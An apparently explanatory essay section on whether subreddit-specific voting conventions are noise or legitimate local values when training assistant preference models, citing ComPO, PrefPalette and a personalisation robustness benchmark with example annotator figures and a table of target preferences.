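For a general assistant, a fixed standard of helpfulness with a few style settings seems the safest choice. Users can ask for humour when they want it, and nobody has to guess which communities they belong to. Guessing also raises privacy concerns, since membership in a subreddit can reveal someone's politics, health or sexuality.

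### Are local conventions noise?

Some researchers see votes as evidence of legitimate local values. Lin and Wei argue that assuming one set of values for everyone marginalises minority norms. The human evaluation in *ComPO* partly supports this. Annotators expected r/Conservative to prefer the community-conditioned reply 50.6% of the time and the ordinary one 27.6%. For r/AskWomen, the figures were 51.1% and 36.7%. Training on the average preferences of all communities may have given both groups replies that suited them less well.

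Communities can also differ in what they find helpful. Historians may need sources, while a beginner needs a simple explanation, and someone on a support forum may want comfort more than a plan. A developer who treated every difference between communities as an error would lose this information.

The opposing view is that votes for wit or agreement are not evidence of helpfulness, however many people cast them. In one of ComPO's examples, a member of r/Conservative asked whether any news source was right about 90% of the time. The ordinary model recommended CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC, among others, while ComPO named *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. All the annotators preferred ComPO's reply. They were probably right that the subreddit would upvote it, but the question was about accuracy, and neither reply gave any evidence that its sources were accurate. The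 annotators also had instructions to treat factual errors as minor, which makes sense for predicting upvotes but not for judging helpfulness.

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that personalised replies should be factually accurate as well as suited to the user. A developer could therefore apply a community's preferences only to replies that have passed an accuracy check.

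Conditioning can also entrench harmful norms. *ComPO* warns that a model may learn a community's stereotypes, reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with the majority. Conditioning only moves the averaging from the whole site to the subreddit, so a minority within r/Conservative is no better represented than before. *PrefPalette* adds that upvotes may reflect what is locally popular rather than desirable, and that accurate models of preference could help people manipulate others.

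The two sides mostly have different target preferences in mind:

| Target preference | Is a label that favours a joke wrong? | Use of the community's name |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a reply's score | No | Give it to the model |
| Write what a community's members like | Usually not | Give it to the model, in training and at use |
| Help the person who asked | Yes, if the other reply helps more | Use it to find and correct bad labels |
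| Represent different groups' values | No | Keep the groups' rewards separate |

A reversed voting convention is a problem even for someone who wants to respect local values. If members upvote replies they disagree with, a model conditioned on the community's identity will learn to write such replies. It will predict the votes correctly but misrepresent members' views. Those labels need reversing before the model can learn what members like.

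The harder disagreement is over what counts as help in a particular community. A developer could show members two replies without their scores and ask which one they would want if they had posted the question. If members of r/explainlikeimfive chose the simpler reply and upvoted it, the voting convention would reflect what they find helpful. If members of another forum upvoted a quip but wanted a serious answer to their own questions, the forum's votes would be noise for training a helpful assistant, even by the community's own standard.
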